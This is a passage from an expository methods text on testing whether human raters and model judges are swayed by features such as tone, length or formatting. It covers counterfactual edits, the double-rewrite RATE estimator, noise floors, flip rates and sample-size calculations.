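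Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group made the same decision with only a short definition. Pairs of raters agreed on 93.7% of posts with the detailed guidelines, 73.9% with the personal question and 72.5% with the short definition. These results suggest that asking raters to apply a common standard has little effect on agreement unless the instructions explain the standard in detail.

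If the rating instructions are prescriptive, a tester can argue from them that a feature should not matter. Röttger and colleagues warn that implicit biases may persist even when the guidance is explicit, so the test is still needed.

With descriptive instructions, the correct label for each rater is whatever that rater thinks. If raters find an insult less hateful when it is worded politely, that is part of their view, and an outsider has no grounds for calling it an error. The tester can still measure the shift, but it is evidence of error only if the raters themselves say that politeness should make no difference.

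A company runs into trouble when it asks raters for their opinions and then uses those opinions as a standard. If it asks "Which answer do you prefer?" and trains a chatbot on the majority's choices, raters who favor longer answers may be answering the question properly, but training on their choices may still damage the chatbot. Röttger and colleagues describe an undesirable middle ground, in which data sets neither capture a range of views nor apply one view consistently. The remedy is for the company to decide what it wants from the ratings and ask raters for that.

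### Ways to decide

Testers can start with the written instructions, because it is fair to hold raters to them. If the instructions for the history answers say "mark an answer correct if every date in it is right", tone is not part of what the raters judge. But instructions have gaps. Röttger and colleagues note that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave some room for interpretation. Testers also can't easily check which rule a rater applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guidelines they rely on, with one exception, a project on antisemitism in which they had to name the guideline for each item. Instructions can also be bad. If they tell raters to reward detail but don't specify whether it must be accurate, raters who follow them will produce poor labels.

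A tester can also show raters both versions and ask whether the difference should affect the rating. The tester should do this only after collecting the ratings, because seeing both versions reveals the purpose of the test. If raters say that tone should not affect ratings of whether a date is correct, but they favoured the confident answers when they saw one version at a time, they have failed by their own standard. This makes the finding hard to dismiss as the tester's opinion. If raters say that the difference should count, their answers are less informative, because they may have understood the target question differently or may hold the bias under test. Some raters will also give whichever answer sounds more respectable.

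Specialists may know better than ordinary raters what a feature does. A historian can tell whether "around 1650" is vague or accurately describes an uncertain date. People targeted by harassment or hate speech may notice things in it that others miss. Röttger and colleagues mention a project in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at them, and another that recruited feminist activists as well as crowd workers. But specialists can share a bias too, and members of an affected group may disagree. A few recruits may not represent the group, and representing it properly is expensive. One study in Röttger and colleagues' review collected labels from 641 people but covered only 15 examples.

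Considering how people will use the labels often settles cases that the other methods leave open. If an editor will use the ratings once, to choose which of 200 existing answers to check first, tone may be an acceptable cue. If a company will train a chatbot on them, tone isn't acceptable, for the reason already given. This approach can fail because people reuse labels. A data set collected to rank existing answers may later train a reward model, and a cue that was acceptable for the original use then becomes unacceptable. Messick wanted evaluators to consider the consequences of using a test, including unintended ones, but admitted that forecasting them is difficult.

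These methods work best together. The tester should base the target question on the intended use and state it in the instructions. Raters and specialists are then most useful for finding cases the instructions don't settle. If they disagree about whether a feature should count, rewriting the question is better than taking a vote.

### Human preference as a standard of bias

When the rater is a model, one shortcut is to call it biased if people don't share its preference. Soumik (2026) used this rule in *Judging the Judges*, giving five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. Most of the judges preferred markdown, but they might have had a good reason, since headings and code blocks can make a technical answer easier to read. Soumik therefore asked people which answer they would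 prefer to read and use. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and Soumik concluded that those four were biased.

The human judgments in this comparison come from only two people, one of them Soumik, who each judged 30 pairs. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, about as often as chance would produce. Soumik excluded a third person, who had chosen the first answer every time. The gap for the most extreme judge is too large for the small sample to explain, but two people are a weak basis for deciding what human readers in general prefer.

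Using more people would improve the estimate, but the rule still couldn't detect a bias that the model shares with people, because it only compares the model's preference with theirs. If people favour confident falsehoods, the rule would count a model as unbiased when it favoured them equally, and would count a model that ignored confidence as biased against confident answers. GPT-4o, one of Soumik's five judges, chose markdown about as often as the two people did. Soumik suggests that its preference may reflect a real advantage in readability, but the match could also come from a taste that the model and the people share for no good reason.

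The rule fails completely when the human raters are being tested, because the tester would be comparing their preference with itself and would find no difference however biased they are. The tester could use a second group of people as the standard, but the comparison would only show that the two groups differ. To say which group is biased, the tester would need a reason to trust one of them on this target question, and that reason, rather than the rule, would determine which features should not matter.

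The rule is defensible for the narrower purpose of predicting which answers a company's readers will like. The readers' preferences are then the target, so a model judge that scores markdown higher than they would is making a mistake.

### Writing the decision down first

A tester who decides a feature's role after seeing the ratings can explain away almost any result. If raters favour long answers, length must have been a sign of thoroughness; if they favour short ones, they must value brevity. To prevent this, the tester should write down three things before collecting any ratings:

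1. **The target question**, in the words that the raters will see. "Is every date in this answer correct?" will do, but "Is this a good answer?" leaves the role of almost every feature open.
2. **The role of each feature**, with the reason for it. For tone, the entry might be: "A cue. People who know a date tend to state it flatly, but changing the tone cannot change whether the date is right."
3. **The expected result.** For a cue or an irrelevant feature, this is no shift. For a feature that is part of what the raters judge, it is a direction, or a statement that the test cannot say anything about bias.

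Walsh and Ivan's experiment shows why the expected result matters. When they added a second copy of each student's answer after the first, the average score fell from 3.11 to 2.82. They had classed the extra text as meaningless and declared structure and organisation irrelevant, so the edit would be expected to leave scores unchanged. They interpreted the fall favourably, as a sign that the system rewards precision. That may be right, because clear communication is one of the skills the assessment covers, but then the repetition was relevant to the score students should receive.

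In another edit, they added a stock sentence promising a respectful and non-judgemental approach, and the average rose to 3.28. They had also grouped this sentence with the meaningless text, though they acknowledged that it adds some meaning. The sentence shows one of the skills that the assessment measures if the student means it, but it is only a cue if the student has memorised it. The rise counts as a bias only in the second case, so a tester who decides which case applies after seeing the scores can choose whether the system looks good or bad.

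## Making an edit that changes only one thing

A tester who has decided that tone should not affect the ratings needs two versions of each answer that differ only in tone. Few edits change only one feature. The confident version is usually shorter too, and its writer may also have corrected a spelling mistake. Anything that an edit alters besides the feature it targets is an *off-target change*. If the two versions get different ratings, an off-target change may be the reason.

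### Four ways to make the versions

Testers have the most control when they leave the item unchanged and edit only a label attached to it. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, for example, model judges scored answers preceded by "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:", the names of a newer and an older language model.

Adding a label to an unlabelled answer is itself a change. One judge, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the unlabelled answers an average of 5.84 out of 10. The average fell to 4.28 when a note said that most earlier reviewers had disliked the answers, but it also fell, to 5.38, when a note said that most had liked them. Some of the larger fall may therefore be a reaction to any note about reviewers. Testers who use labels should compare two labels rather than a label and no label, because if that reaction is the same for both, the comparison removes it. Here, that leaves a difference of 1.10 points.

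Mechanical edits apply one fixed rule to every item, such as repeating the last paragraph or scrambling the letters in 30% of the words. The tester knows exactly which characters changed, and anyone can reproduce the edit. But these rules don't account for meaning. If letter scrambling also applies to numbers, it can turn 1648 into 1684 and make a correct answer wrong. Repeating text makes an answer longer, but it also makes the writer look careless. When Walsh and Ivan doubled their students' answers and the scores fell, the cause could have been either the length or the apparent carelessness.

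Changing a feature like tone usually requires rewriting the text, because no simple rule turns a hedged answer into a confident one that sounds natural. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to rewrite texts by changing one feature and nothing else. It nearly always corrected spelling mistakes, whatever feature it was supposed to change. When the text was a question, it often answered the question instead of rewriting it. Asked to make a positive text negative, it changed what a criminal justice degree "is able to" do into what it is "unable to" do, which reversed the claim. Human rewriters can make similar mistakes, and they may also disagree about what counts as confident.

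The least controlled method is to generate a new answer under a different style instruction, such as "answer cautiously" instead of "answer confidently". The new answer may contain different facts, examples or dates, and a model told to hedge may also refuse more questions. Reber and colleagues object to a similar method, which gives a model guidance such as "respond in a kind way", because nothing ensures that the two answers match in other respects. A company can still compare such answers to learn how raters would react to a more cautious chatbot. But the comparison is an invariance test only if someone checks that each pair of answers deserves the same label.

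An older experiment, *Perceptual Models of Machine-Edited Text* (Merkhofer, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021), gives some idea of how much meaning different edits lose. It collected 14,400 judgements of sentences that six automatic systems had edited. Judges saw two edited versions of a sentence and chose the one that better preserved its meaning. In a separate task, they chose the one that seemed more likely to have been altered by a machine. The table shows how often each system beat the others on sentences from scientific abstracts.

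| Edit | Preserved meaning better | Looked less machine-made |
|---|---|---|
| Replace characters with lookalikes | 79% | 54% |
| Replace one word with a paraphrase | 74% | 60% |
| Swap one to three letters for unlikely ones | 67% | 46% |
| Translate into Portuguese and back | 55% | 55% |
| Rewrite to fit a new sentence structure | 17% | 21% |
| Generate from a compressed numerical code | 7% | 20% |

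The small replacements kept the meaning better than the full rewrites did. Current language models are much better rewriters than these systems were, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the two columns probably still differ. Swapping letters preserved meaning better than translation but looked more like the work of a machine. Merkhofer and colleagues point out that the reverse can also happen, since transposing the digits of a measurement destroys its meaning without leaving a visible sign. A tester therefore has to check both that the edited version reads naturally and that its content is still correct.

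### Why a textual edit is a bundle of changes

Even a careful rewriter cannot change only the tone of an answer, because changing the tone requires changing the words. They could make an answer more confident by deleting "I think", adding "certainly" or opening with "It is well established that". Each of these edits affects the length, vocabulary and rhythm differently, and raters may like one and find another pushy.

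*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in tests of medical language models. A tester can change a patient's gender by replacing the pronouns or by writing "patient gender: female", and a model's output may differ between the two edits. The assumption that this choice makes no difference is called *treatment variation irrelevance*. If it is false for edits to tone, there is no single "effect of tone", because each way of changing the tone has its own effect.

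Yang and colleagues list three ways to deal with this. A tester can narrow the claim until only one edit fits it, such as deleting "I think" from the start of an answer. A tester can also show that several wordings all give about the same shift, or establish conditions under which an average over the wordings is still meaningful. The researchers pursue a version of the last approach and compare each edit with a harmless paraphrase, since rewording alone can change a model's answers. For a company that wants to know whether its raters favour confidence in general, trying several wordings is the most direct of the three, because the company would not learn much from a narrow claim about "I think".

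### What raters infer from the edit

An edit can also change what raters believe about things the text never mentions. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) studies this problem in political science, where researchers often describe an imaginary situation and vary one detail. Suppose half the participants read that a country developing nuclear weapons is "a democracy", and half read that it is "not a democracy". If the first group is less willing to attack it, the researcher would like to attribute the difference to democracy. But the label also changes where people think the country is, so the first group may be reluctant to attack because they are picturing somewhere in Europe.

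Two versions are *information equivalent* if they leave such background beliefs the same. If $B_i(Z)$ stands for participant $i$'s background beliefs after reading version $Z$, the condition is

$$B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Assigning the versions at random makes the two groups of people alike before they read anything, but it does not stop an edit from also changing their beliefs about other features. Dafoe and colleagues propose that people know roughly which attributes go together in the real world and revise their beliefs accordingly. The factors that would confound a study of real democracies, such as trade and geography, should then also confound an experiment with imaginary ones. They found substantial evidence for this pattern.

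The same thing can happen with the history answers. If an answer is hedged, raters may assume that a student wrote it or that historians dispute the date.

A researcher can check for such inferences with a *placebo test*, which means asking raters about something the edit should not affect. After collecting the ratings, the researcher could ask both groups whether the writer probably had a reference book available. If the group that read confident answers says yes more often, the edit has also changed its beliefs about the writer. Dafoe and colleagues recommend asking several such questions, each about a belief that the edit could plausibly change and that could plausibly affect the rating.

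They also tried three remedies, mainly in an extended version of an earlier study about attacking democracies:

- **Asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract** did not work.
- **Stating the background details** made beliefs about those details, and about closely related ones, more similar between the groups, but not beliefs about other things. For the history answers, this would mean telling raters that one chatbot wrote them all.
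- **Building chance into the scenario** tended to make all the background beliefs more similar, though it raises problems of its own. Raters might read that a computer had picked the tone of each answer at random, so that the tone reveals nothing about the writer. They would then also know that the study is about tone.

If the correct label is the same for both versions, raters who label them differently have still made an error, even if the edit changed what they inferred about the writer. But such inferences, like other off-target changes, matter to anyone who wants to identify the bias or remove it. If raters mark hedged answers down because they imagine a student wrote them, telling them that one chatbot wrote every answer might solve the problem, but it wouldn't help if they simply prefer assertive prose.

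### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues developed a partial cure for off-target changes. They wanted to know which features raise the scores that reward models give, and their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), has four steps:

1. Start with an answer that has one value of the feature, such as a hedged tone.
2. Have a model rewrite it with the other value, here a confident tone, and change nothing else.
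3. Have the model rewrite that version back to the original value.
4. Score the two rewrites and subtract the hedged score from the confident one.

Here is an invented example, in which the original answer contains typing errors.

| Version | Tone | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Hedged | Yes | 5.0 |
| First rewrite | Confident | No | 5.5 |
| Second rewrite | Hedged | No | 5.2 |

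Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a naive shift of 0.5, which mixes the effects of tone and correct spelling. Both rewrites are free of typing errors, so the difference between them, 5.5 − 5.2 = 0.3, is the corrected shift. The remaining 0.2 comes from passing the answer through the rewriter.

In symbols, let $R$ be the score and $\text{Re}(y, w)$ the result of rewriting text $y$ to have tone $w$. For an answer $y$ that starts out hedged, the corrected difference is

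$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(y, \text{confident})\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, \text{confident}), \text{hedged})\big).$$

If the answer starts confident, the model first hedges it and then restores the confidence. The tester again subtracts the hedged version's score from the confident version's. The estimate is the average of these differences over all answers.

One of the method's two assumptions is that the rewriter's off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. A rewriter that corrects typing errors every time satisfies this assumption, but one that changes the length may not. If it shortens answers when it makes them confident and lengthens them when it hedges them, the two rewrites still differ in length, and the corrected shift still includes any effect of length on the ratings. The criminal justice answer shows a worse case. A reward model scored it 0.107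 originally, 0.039 after the rewrite that introduced "unable to" and reversed the claim, and 0.109 after the second rewrite, which made the claim positive again. The corrected difference is 0.070 and the uncorrected one 0.068, so rewriting twice did not remove the effect of the reversed claim.

The other assumption is that off-target changes add the same amount to the score whatever the tone. Suppose that typing errors lower the score of a hedged answer by 0.2 points but that of a confident one by 0.5, because they look worse in an answer that sounds sure. The confident version with typing errors would score 5.0, the same as the hedged original. Tone would not affect the scores of answers with typing errors, but RATE would still report a shift of 0.3, because it compares only answers without them. The assumption can also fail near the top of a rating scale, where an answer has little room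 to gain from confidence.

Reber and colleagues prove that if both assumptions hold, scores are bounded, and the answers are a random sample, then the estimate is correct on average and its typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of answers. They present the proof only as a demonstration that the method can work.

Their main experiment tested a feature that should have no effect: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did. In one example, a misspelled review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. It stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o restored the vowel. Starting with a vowel therefore seems to lower the score by two points if the original is compared with the first rewrite, but has no effect if the two rewrites are compared. Over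 the whole collection, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of the two groups of reviews both moved further below zero as the share of misspelled words grew, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

This was a favourable test because GPT-4o corrects typing errors in both directions and a first letter is unlikely to affect how much they matter. A second, less tidy experiment estimated the effect of length on how a program classifies reviews as positive or negative, while making long reviews more and more likely to be positive. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the link between length and positivity grew stronger, and RATE's did not. Neither experiment shows that the assumptions hold for a feature like confidence, which is harder to separate from what an answer claims.

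RATE found a much smaller effect of length on existing reward models' scores than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the previously reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. But a plain comparison is not an invariance test, so this result does not show that a careful test with one rewrite would exaggerate the effect as much.

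The method is cheap, at least when the raters are models. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. With human raters, the ratings are the main expense, and RATE needs them only for the two rewrites. Having some raters score the originals too is still worthwhile, because a gap between the scores of the originals and the second rewrites shows how much the rewriter changed besides the feature.

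### Checking the edits

A tester should check that the edit changed the feature. People who take no part in the main test can read one version of each answer and rate how confident the writer sounds. If both versions sound equally confident to them, a shift of zero in the main test doesn't show that raters ignore confidence. A historian can then compare the two versions claim by claim, without knowing which is the original, to confirm that the content is the same. The tester can also repeat the test with several wordings of the edit. If deleting hedges and adding "certainly" both raise the ratings by about nine points, the shift is unlikely to come from the quirks of one phrase.

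*Inside the Unfair Judge* reports one of the more thorough checks that edits left content unchanged. Two of its edits rewrote the answers' prose, one to change the length and the other the tone. Six computer science graduate students compared 250 edited answers of each kind with the originals, with three students rating each pair. They rated factual consistency, logical coherence, completeness and overall quality from 1 (the edited answer is much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning equivalent. The average ratings ranged from 2.94 to 3.02. Depending on the criterion and the edit, between 2.1% and 6.3% of individual ratings were below 3. The students agreed with one another well beyond chance (a kappa of 0.73 for the length edits and 0.69 for the tone edits, where 1 is perfect agreement).

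A statistical test also supported the claim that each average lay within 0.30 of 3, a margin fixed beforehand. That margin is wide, because 0.30 is 7.5% of the range from 1 to 5, equivalent to about 0.7 points on the judges' scale of 1 to 10, and Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by only 0.60 when the answers became shorter. The test could therefore have missed a real loss of quality as large as that drop in scores. The averages themselves are more reassuring, since all were within 0.06 of 3.

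The study's check of attached notes, which barely affected the human raters, has a different weakness. For each of four kinds of note, three students compared 250 pairs side by side and could see that the answers were identical, while a judge scored one version at a time. A note saying that most reviewers found an answer unhelpful could be real evidence about its quality, so students who saw only the version with the note might also have marked it down.

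Checkers may also share the bias under test. For example, the treaty answer becomes wrong when a rewriter drops "around" from "around 1650", but checkers who like a confident tone may feel that the tone makes up for the error and rate the two versions as equal. The check then passes an edit that changed the correct label. When an edit changes only the tone, the same checkers may rate the confident version as better. If the tester discards every pair that they don't rate as equal, the test loses the answers on which the bias is strongest, and the measured shift will be too small.

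Narrow questions reduce this risk. The answer to "Does either version give a date that the other does not?" depends less on taste than the answer to "Which version is better?" In the students' ratings, overall quality had the lowest average for both kinds of edit, and *Inside the Unfair Judge* attributes this to small changes of style that the students noticed. A short program can also list the names, dates and numbers in each version and flag any that differ. A confident tone would not affect its results, but it would find 1650 in both versions of the treaty answer and miss the lost "around", so a person still has to read both versions.

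## Measuring the shift and separating it from noise

The tester must decide which raters see which of the two versions of each answer. This choice affects how many ratings the test needs and how easily raters notice the edit. The tester must then compare the measured change in ratings with the change that would occur without bias.

### Who sees which version

The safest design shows each rater only one version of an answer, as in the history example, but it is less precise because raters differ in strictness. The peer-review experiment by Goldberg and colleagues gave estimated standard deviations of 0.5 points for strictness and 0.9 for noise. With those values and $n$ scores per version, each from a different person, the estimated shift has a variance of $2(0.5^2 + 0.9^2)/n = 2.12/n$. If the same people scored both versions, their strictness would cancel and the variance would be $2(0.9^2)/n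 = 1.62/n$, about a quarter less.

A tester can get most of this gain without showing anyone the same answer twice. One group of raters judges half of the answers in the hedged tone and the rest in the confident tone, and a second group judges each answer in the opposite tone. A strict rater then lowers the averages for both tones about equally. Raters see a mixture of tones, but they would in ordinary answers too.

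In a second design, each rater judges both versions of an answer at different times. This compares the same person's verdicts on the same claims, but memory of the first verdict can hide a bias. Judging everything twice also takes time and money. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that it can make raters careless and easily distracted, or lead them to relax their standards when tired.

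Raters' standards can also change between sessions. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. Each annotator's new scores correlated only moderately with their own old ones, and more strongly with the other annotator's new scores (0.678). Some of this is unsurprising, because the set included texts on which the two had strongly disagreed, and extreme scores tend to move back towards the middle. Still, if everyone saw the hedged versions in the first session and the confident ones in the second, a tester could mistake such a change for an effect of tone.

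Half of the raters should see the confident version first. The tester can also analyse everyone's first ratings separately, since memory of the other version can't have affected them. If the shift is larger in those ratings than in the full set, the raters were probably repeating their earlier ratings in the second session.

In the third design, raters see both versions side by side and choose the better one. This removes differences between raters, sessions and answers at once, but it also draws attention to the edit. For example, if two versions of a history answer differ only in tone, a rater asked which is more likely to be correct can base the choice only on tone.

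Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, compared side-by-side choices with separate scores, using four language models as judges. Both answers in each pair followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, but one was more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The models gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs when they scored them one at a time from 1 to 7. They declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs when choosing between the two, although they were allowed to declare ties and were told to judge only the formatting.

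In another experiment, Tripathi and colleagues started with pairs of different answers, rewrote the one a model had rejected, and asked the model again. The model's preference changed in about 35% of cases when it chose between answers and in 9% when it scored them separately. A seven-point scale may be too coarse to show slight preferences, which could explain some of the gap. With human raters, rewriting only the rejected answers would exaggerate the shift, because an answer that lost partly by bad luck tends to do better next time even if nobody edits it. The tester should therefore choose which answers to edit without looking at earlier results.

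Side-by-side comparison is still the right format when the labels being tested are choices between answers, as in most chatbot training. The tester can hide the edit by pairing each version with the same rival answer. Half of the raters compare the hedged version with the rival, and the other half compare the confident version with it. The shift is the difference between the two versions' win rates.

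### Three ways to summarise the change

The shift, as defined at the start, has a sign that gives the direction of the change. The *flip rate* is the share of items whose label differs between the two versions, in either direction. A third measure is the probability that a randomly chosen rating of the confident version, $R_c$, is higher than one of the hedged version, $R_h$, with ties counting as half:

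$$A = P(R_c > R_h) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(R_c = R_h).$$

An $A$ of 0.5 means that neither version tends to get higher ratings. For yes-or-no labels, $A$ adds no information beyond the shift, because it always equals one half plus half the shift. If raters accept an answer 40% of the time when it is hedged and 60% when it is confident, the shift is 0.2 and $A$ is 0.6.

On a longer scale, the two measures can even differ in direction. Suppose every rater gives the hedged version a 3 out of 5, while 60% give the confident version a 4 and 40% give it a 1. The confident version gets the higher rating 60% of the time, so $A$ is 0.6, but its average is only 2.8, so the shift is −0.2. The shift is more useful to a company that averages its scores. $A$ is more useful when it is unclear whether the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 4 to 5, because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

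### The noise floor

A flip rate is hard to interpret on its own, because labels flip even when nobody edits anything. The *noise floor* is the flip rate between two ratings of the same version. For yes-or-no labels, a short calculation relates the flip rate after an edit to the noise floor.

Let $p$ be the probability that a rater accepts the hedged version of an answer, and $q$ the probability for the confident version. If the two ratings are independent, the labels differ when one rating is a yes and the other a no, so the expected flip rate is

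$$p(1-q) + q(1-p).$$

Two ratings of the hedged version differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two ratings of the confident version with probability $2q(1-q)$. The average of these floors is $p(1-p) + q(1-q)$. Subtracting it from the flip rate leaves

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - p(1-p) - q(1-q) = (q-p)^2.$$

The excess over the floor is thus the square of the shift. With $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.6$, the flip rate is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 and the floor is 0.48. This shift of 20 percentage points adds only 4 points to the flip rate, even though it is large enough for tone to decide most labels when 101 raters vote.

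| Hedged accepted | Confident accepted | Shift | Flip rate | Average floor | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The unbiased raters in the first row flip more often than the biased raters in the last two, because the flip rate depends mostly on how undecided raters are. Measuring the floor on only one version can mislead a tester further. In the third row, two ratings of the hedged version differ 48% of the time, so the 44% flip rate would be below that floor even though the raters are biased.

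In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) derived this relation for tests of AI systems that make decisions about patients. They also measured how often such systems change a decision when the case stays the same. For their main model, decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between repeated runs. The rate was lowest for moving a patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for urging caution with controlled drugs (17.9%). The model had no criteria for when to urge caution, which may explain part of that instability. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

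Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing for a directional bias with McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose labels flipped. If there is no bias, a flip from no to yes is as likely as one from yes to no. In the example with $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.6$, 36% of pairs flip towards the confident version and 16% towards the hedged one. The flip rate is the sum of the two, 52%, so it doesn't show the direction.

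A flip rate can reveal effects that cancel in the average. If confidence raises the acceptance probability by 0.2 for half the answers and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half, the signed shift is zero, but the flip rate exceeds the floor by 0.04.

### Rewording as a baseline

Rating the same text twice may underestimate the noise, because any rewording can change a rater's answer. Yang and colleagues tested this in language models with 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender was irrelevant. When they swapped every gendered word, a model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each original question, changing about the same share of the text, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference is small enough to be chance (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% is not evidence that the model responds to gender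 in particular. A larger model changed fewer answers, 7.4% for the gender swap and 6.0% for the paraphrase, but the difference between the two edits was statistically significant (p = 0.038).

The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit does, or the effect of heavier rewording would look like a bias. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of the text they reworded from 5% to 60%, a model's flip rate on whether a patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14%.

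Yang and colleagues used this baseline to reanalyse a study of 100 patient descriptions, which had concluded that models' decisions about care were sensitive to the patient's gender and style of writing. They tested four kinds of edit on two models. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and all 5 involved the smaller model and the edit that added expressive words such as "really". In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the unedited text did, but in 12 of those 14 it did not change them significantly more than a paraphrase did.

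These results don't prove that the models ignore gender. With 100 descriptions, the tests could have missed small effects, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning raises the baseline. But the method can find real effects. When Yang and colleagues asked the two models "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% and 96% of the answers, far above the baseline.

It also found a more subtle bias. Two other models read 4,472 biographies and classified each person as a professor or a nurse. Changing a man's biography into a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to turn a 50% probability into 38%. But the probabilities were usually so far from 50% that few answers changed. For the larger model, the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points above the paraphrase baseline. A tester who looked only at the flip rate might have dismissed a clear and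 consistent bias.

### The floor for human raters

Tests of human raters need a noise floor too, but researchers seldom measure it. According to a count cited in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, reported whether annotators gave consistent labels when they judged the same items again.

The human floor varies with the question, so a floor from one rating task is a poor guide to another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were, then rated the same pairs again after a long delay and in reversed order. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, depending on the kind of similarity. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators twice marked errors in Italian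 descriptions of video clips. They were fairly consistent about wording that sounded like English (a kappa of 0.66) but not about missing names (0.19).

If the average difference between ratings of the hedged and confident answers is 0.3 points when direction is ignored, it could be entirely noise. In the signed shift, random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel. The signed shift still has a margin of error, which shrinks as the tester collects more ratings.

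It is less clear whether harmless rewording affects people as much as it affects models. Li, Papay and Klinger provide some evidence in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025), although they changed the instructions rather than the items. People rated how offensive some texts were and named the emotion in others. Each person saw one version of the instructions per task, and ten people judged each text under each version. Five of the nine changes to the instructions significantly altered the offensiveness ratings, and three of nine altered the emotion labels.

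Some of these changes were substantial, such as replacing five named labels with a scale from 1 to 7. But reversing the order of the labels also affected the offensiveness ratings, and misspelling the labels affected the choice of emotion. Changing a conjunction or switching to capital letters had no significant effect in either task. People may be fairly robust to trivial rewording, but a tester should still give everyone identical instructions.

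Li and colleagues also measured how far each change moved the distribution of labels for a text. The average distance was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for five language models, where 0 means no change. This difference doesn't show that people were more sensitive, because each text and version had only 10 human labels but 100 from each model, and, as Li and colleagues note, small samples differ more by chance. Having a second group of people label the texts under the original instructions would show how much of the 0.32 is noise.

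For human raters, the most informative test of tone therefore uses three versions of each answer: the original, a confident rewrite, and a paraphrase that keeps the original tone but changes about as many words as the confident rewrite. The tester subtracts the rating shift for the paraphrase from the shift for the confident rewrite. Like rewriting twice, this removes effects that any rewrite would have. It requires 50% more ratings than a test with two versions, and someone must check that the paraphrase kept the tone.

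### How many ratings are enough

Suppose the tester wants to detect a change in acceptance from $p$ to $q$. The number of independent ratings needed for each version is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big]}{(q-p)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no shift, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists. For acceptance rates of 0.4 and 0.6, the required sample size is 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 94 ratings per version.

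Smaller shifts take many more ratings to detect. The difference between 62% and 71% in the original history example requires about 430 ratings per version. With a single rating of each version of the 200 answers, this 9-point gap would be just short of statistical significance.

The same formula shows that flip rates are less efficient than the signed shift. To distinguish a flip rate of 0.52 from a floor of 0.48, the tester would need about 2,450 pairs of ratings with the edit and another 2,450 without it. That is 9,800 ratings, compared with the 188 the tester would need to detect the same bias using the signed shift.

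These figures assume independent ratings, but ratings from the same person are usually correlated. If each rater judges $m$ answers, all in one tone, and two ratings by the same rater have correlation $\rho$, the tester needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many ratings. With ten answers per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the 94 ratings become about 180. Li and colleagues treated all responses as independent although each person judged about 20 texts, so some of their significant results may reflect unusual raters in one group.

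### Many ratings of few items

A tester could also collect 94 ratings of each version of a single answer. This would measure the effect of tone on that answer precisely, but the tester would learn little about history answers in general. A confident tone may raise ratings more for an answer about an obscure treaty than for one about a famous battle, and the tester can't measure that variation by adding raters to a single answer.

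Bellibatlu and colleagues first measured the noise floor on four patient cases and got 13.6%, with two of the six decisions apparently never changing. With sixteen cases, the floor was 8.7% and the decisions ranked differently. The 8.7% figure comes from 4,320 comparisons. If these were all independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 7.8% to 9.5%. They instead resampled whole cases and got an interval from 5.6% to 11.7%. Because they had picked the cases by hand, they don't claim that even this wider interval applies to patients in general.

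A *mixed model* handles variation between items and between raters at once. It extends the model of ratings from the earlier proof. For rater $j$ judging item $i$, let $c = 1$ if the version is confident and $c = 0$ if it is hedged:

$$r_{ij} = \alpha + a_i + b_j + (\beta + s_i + t_j)\,c + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

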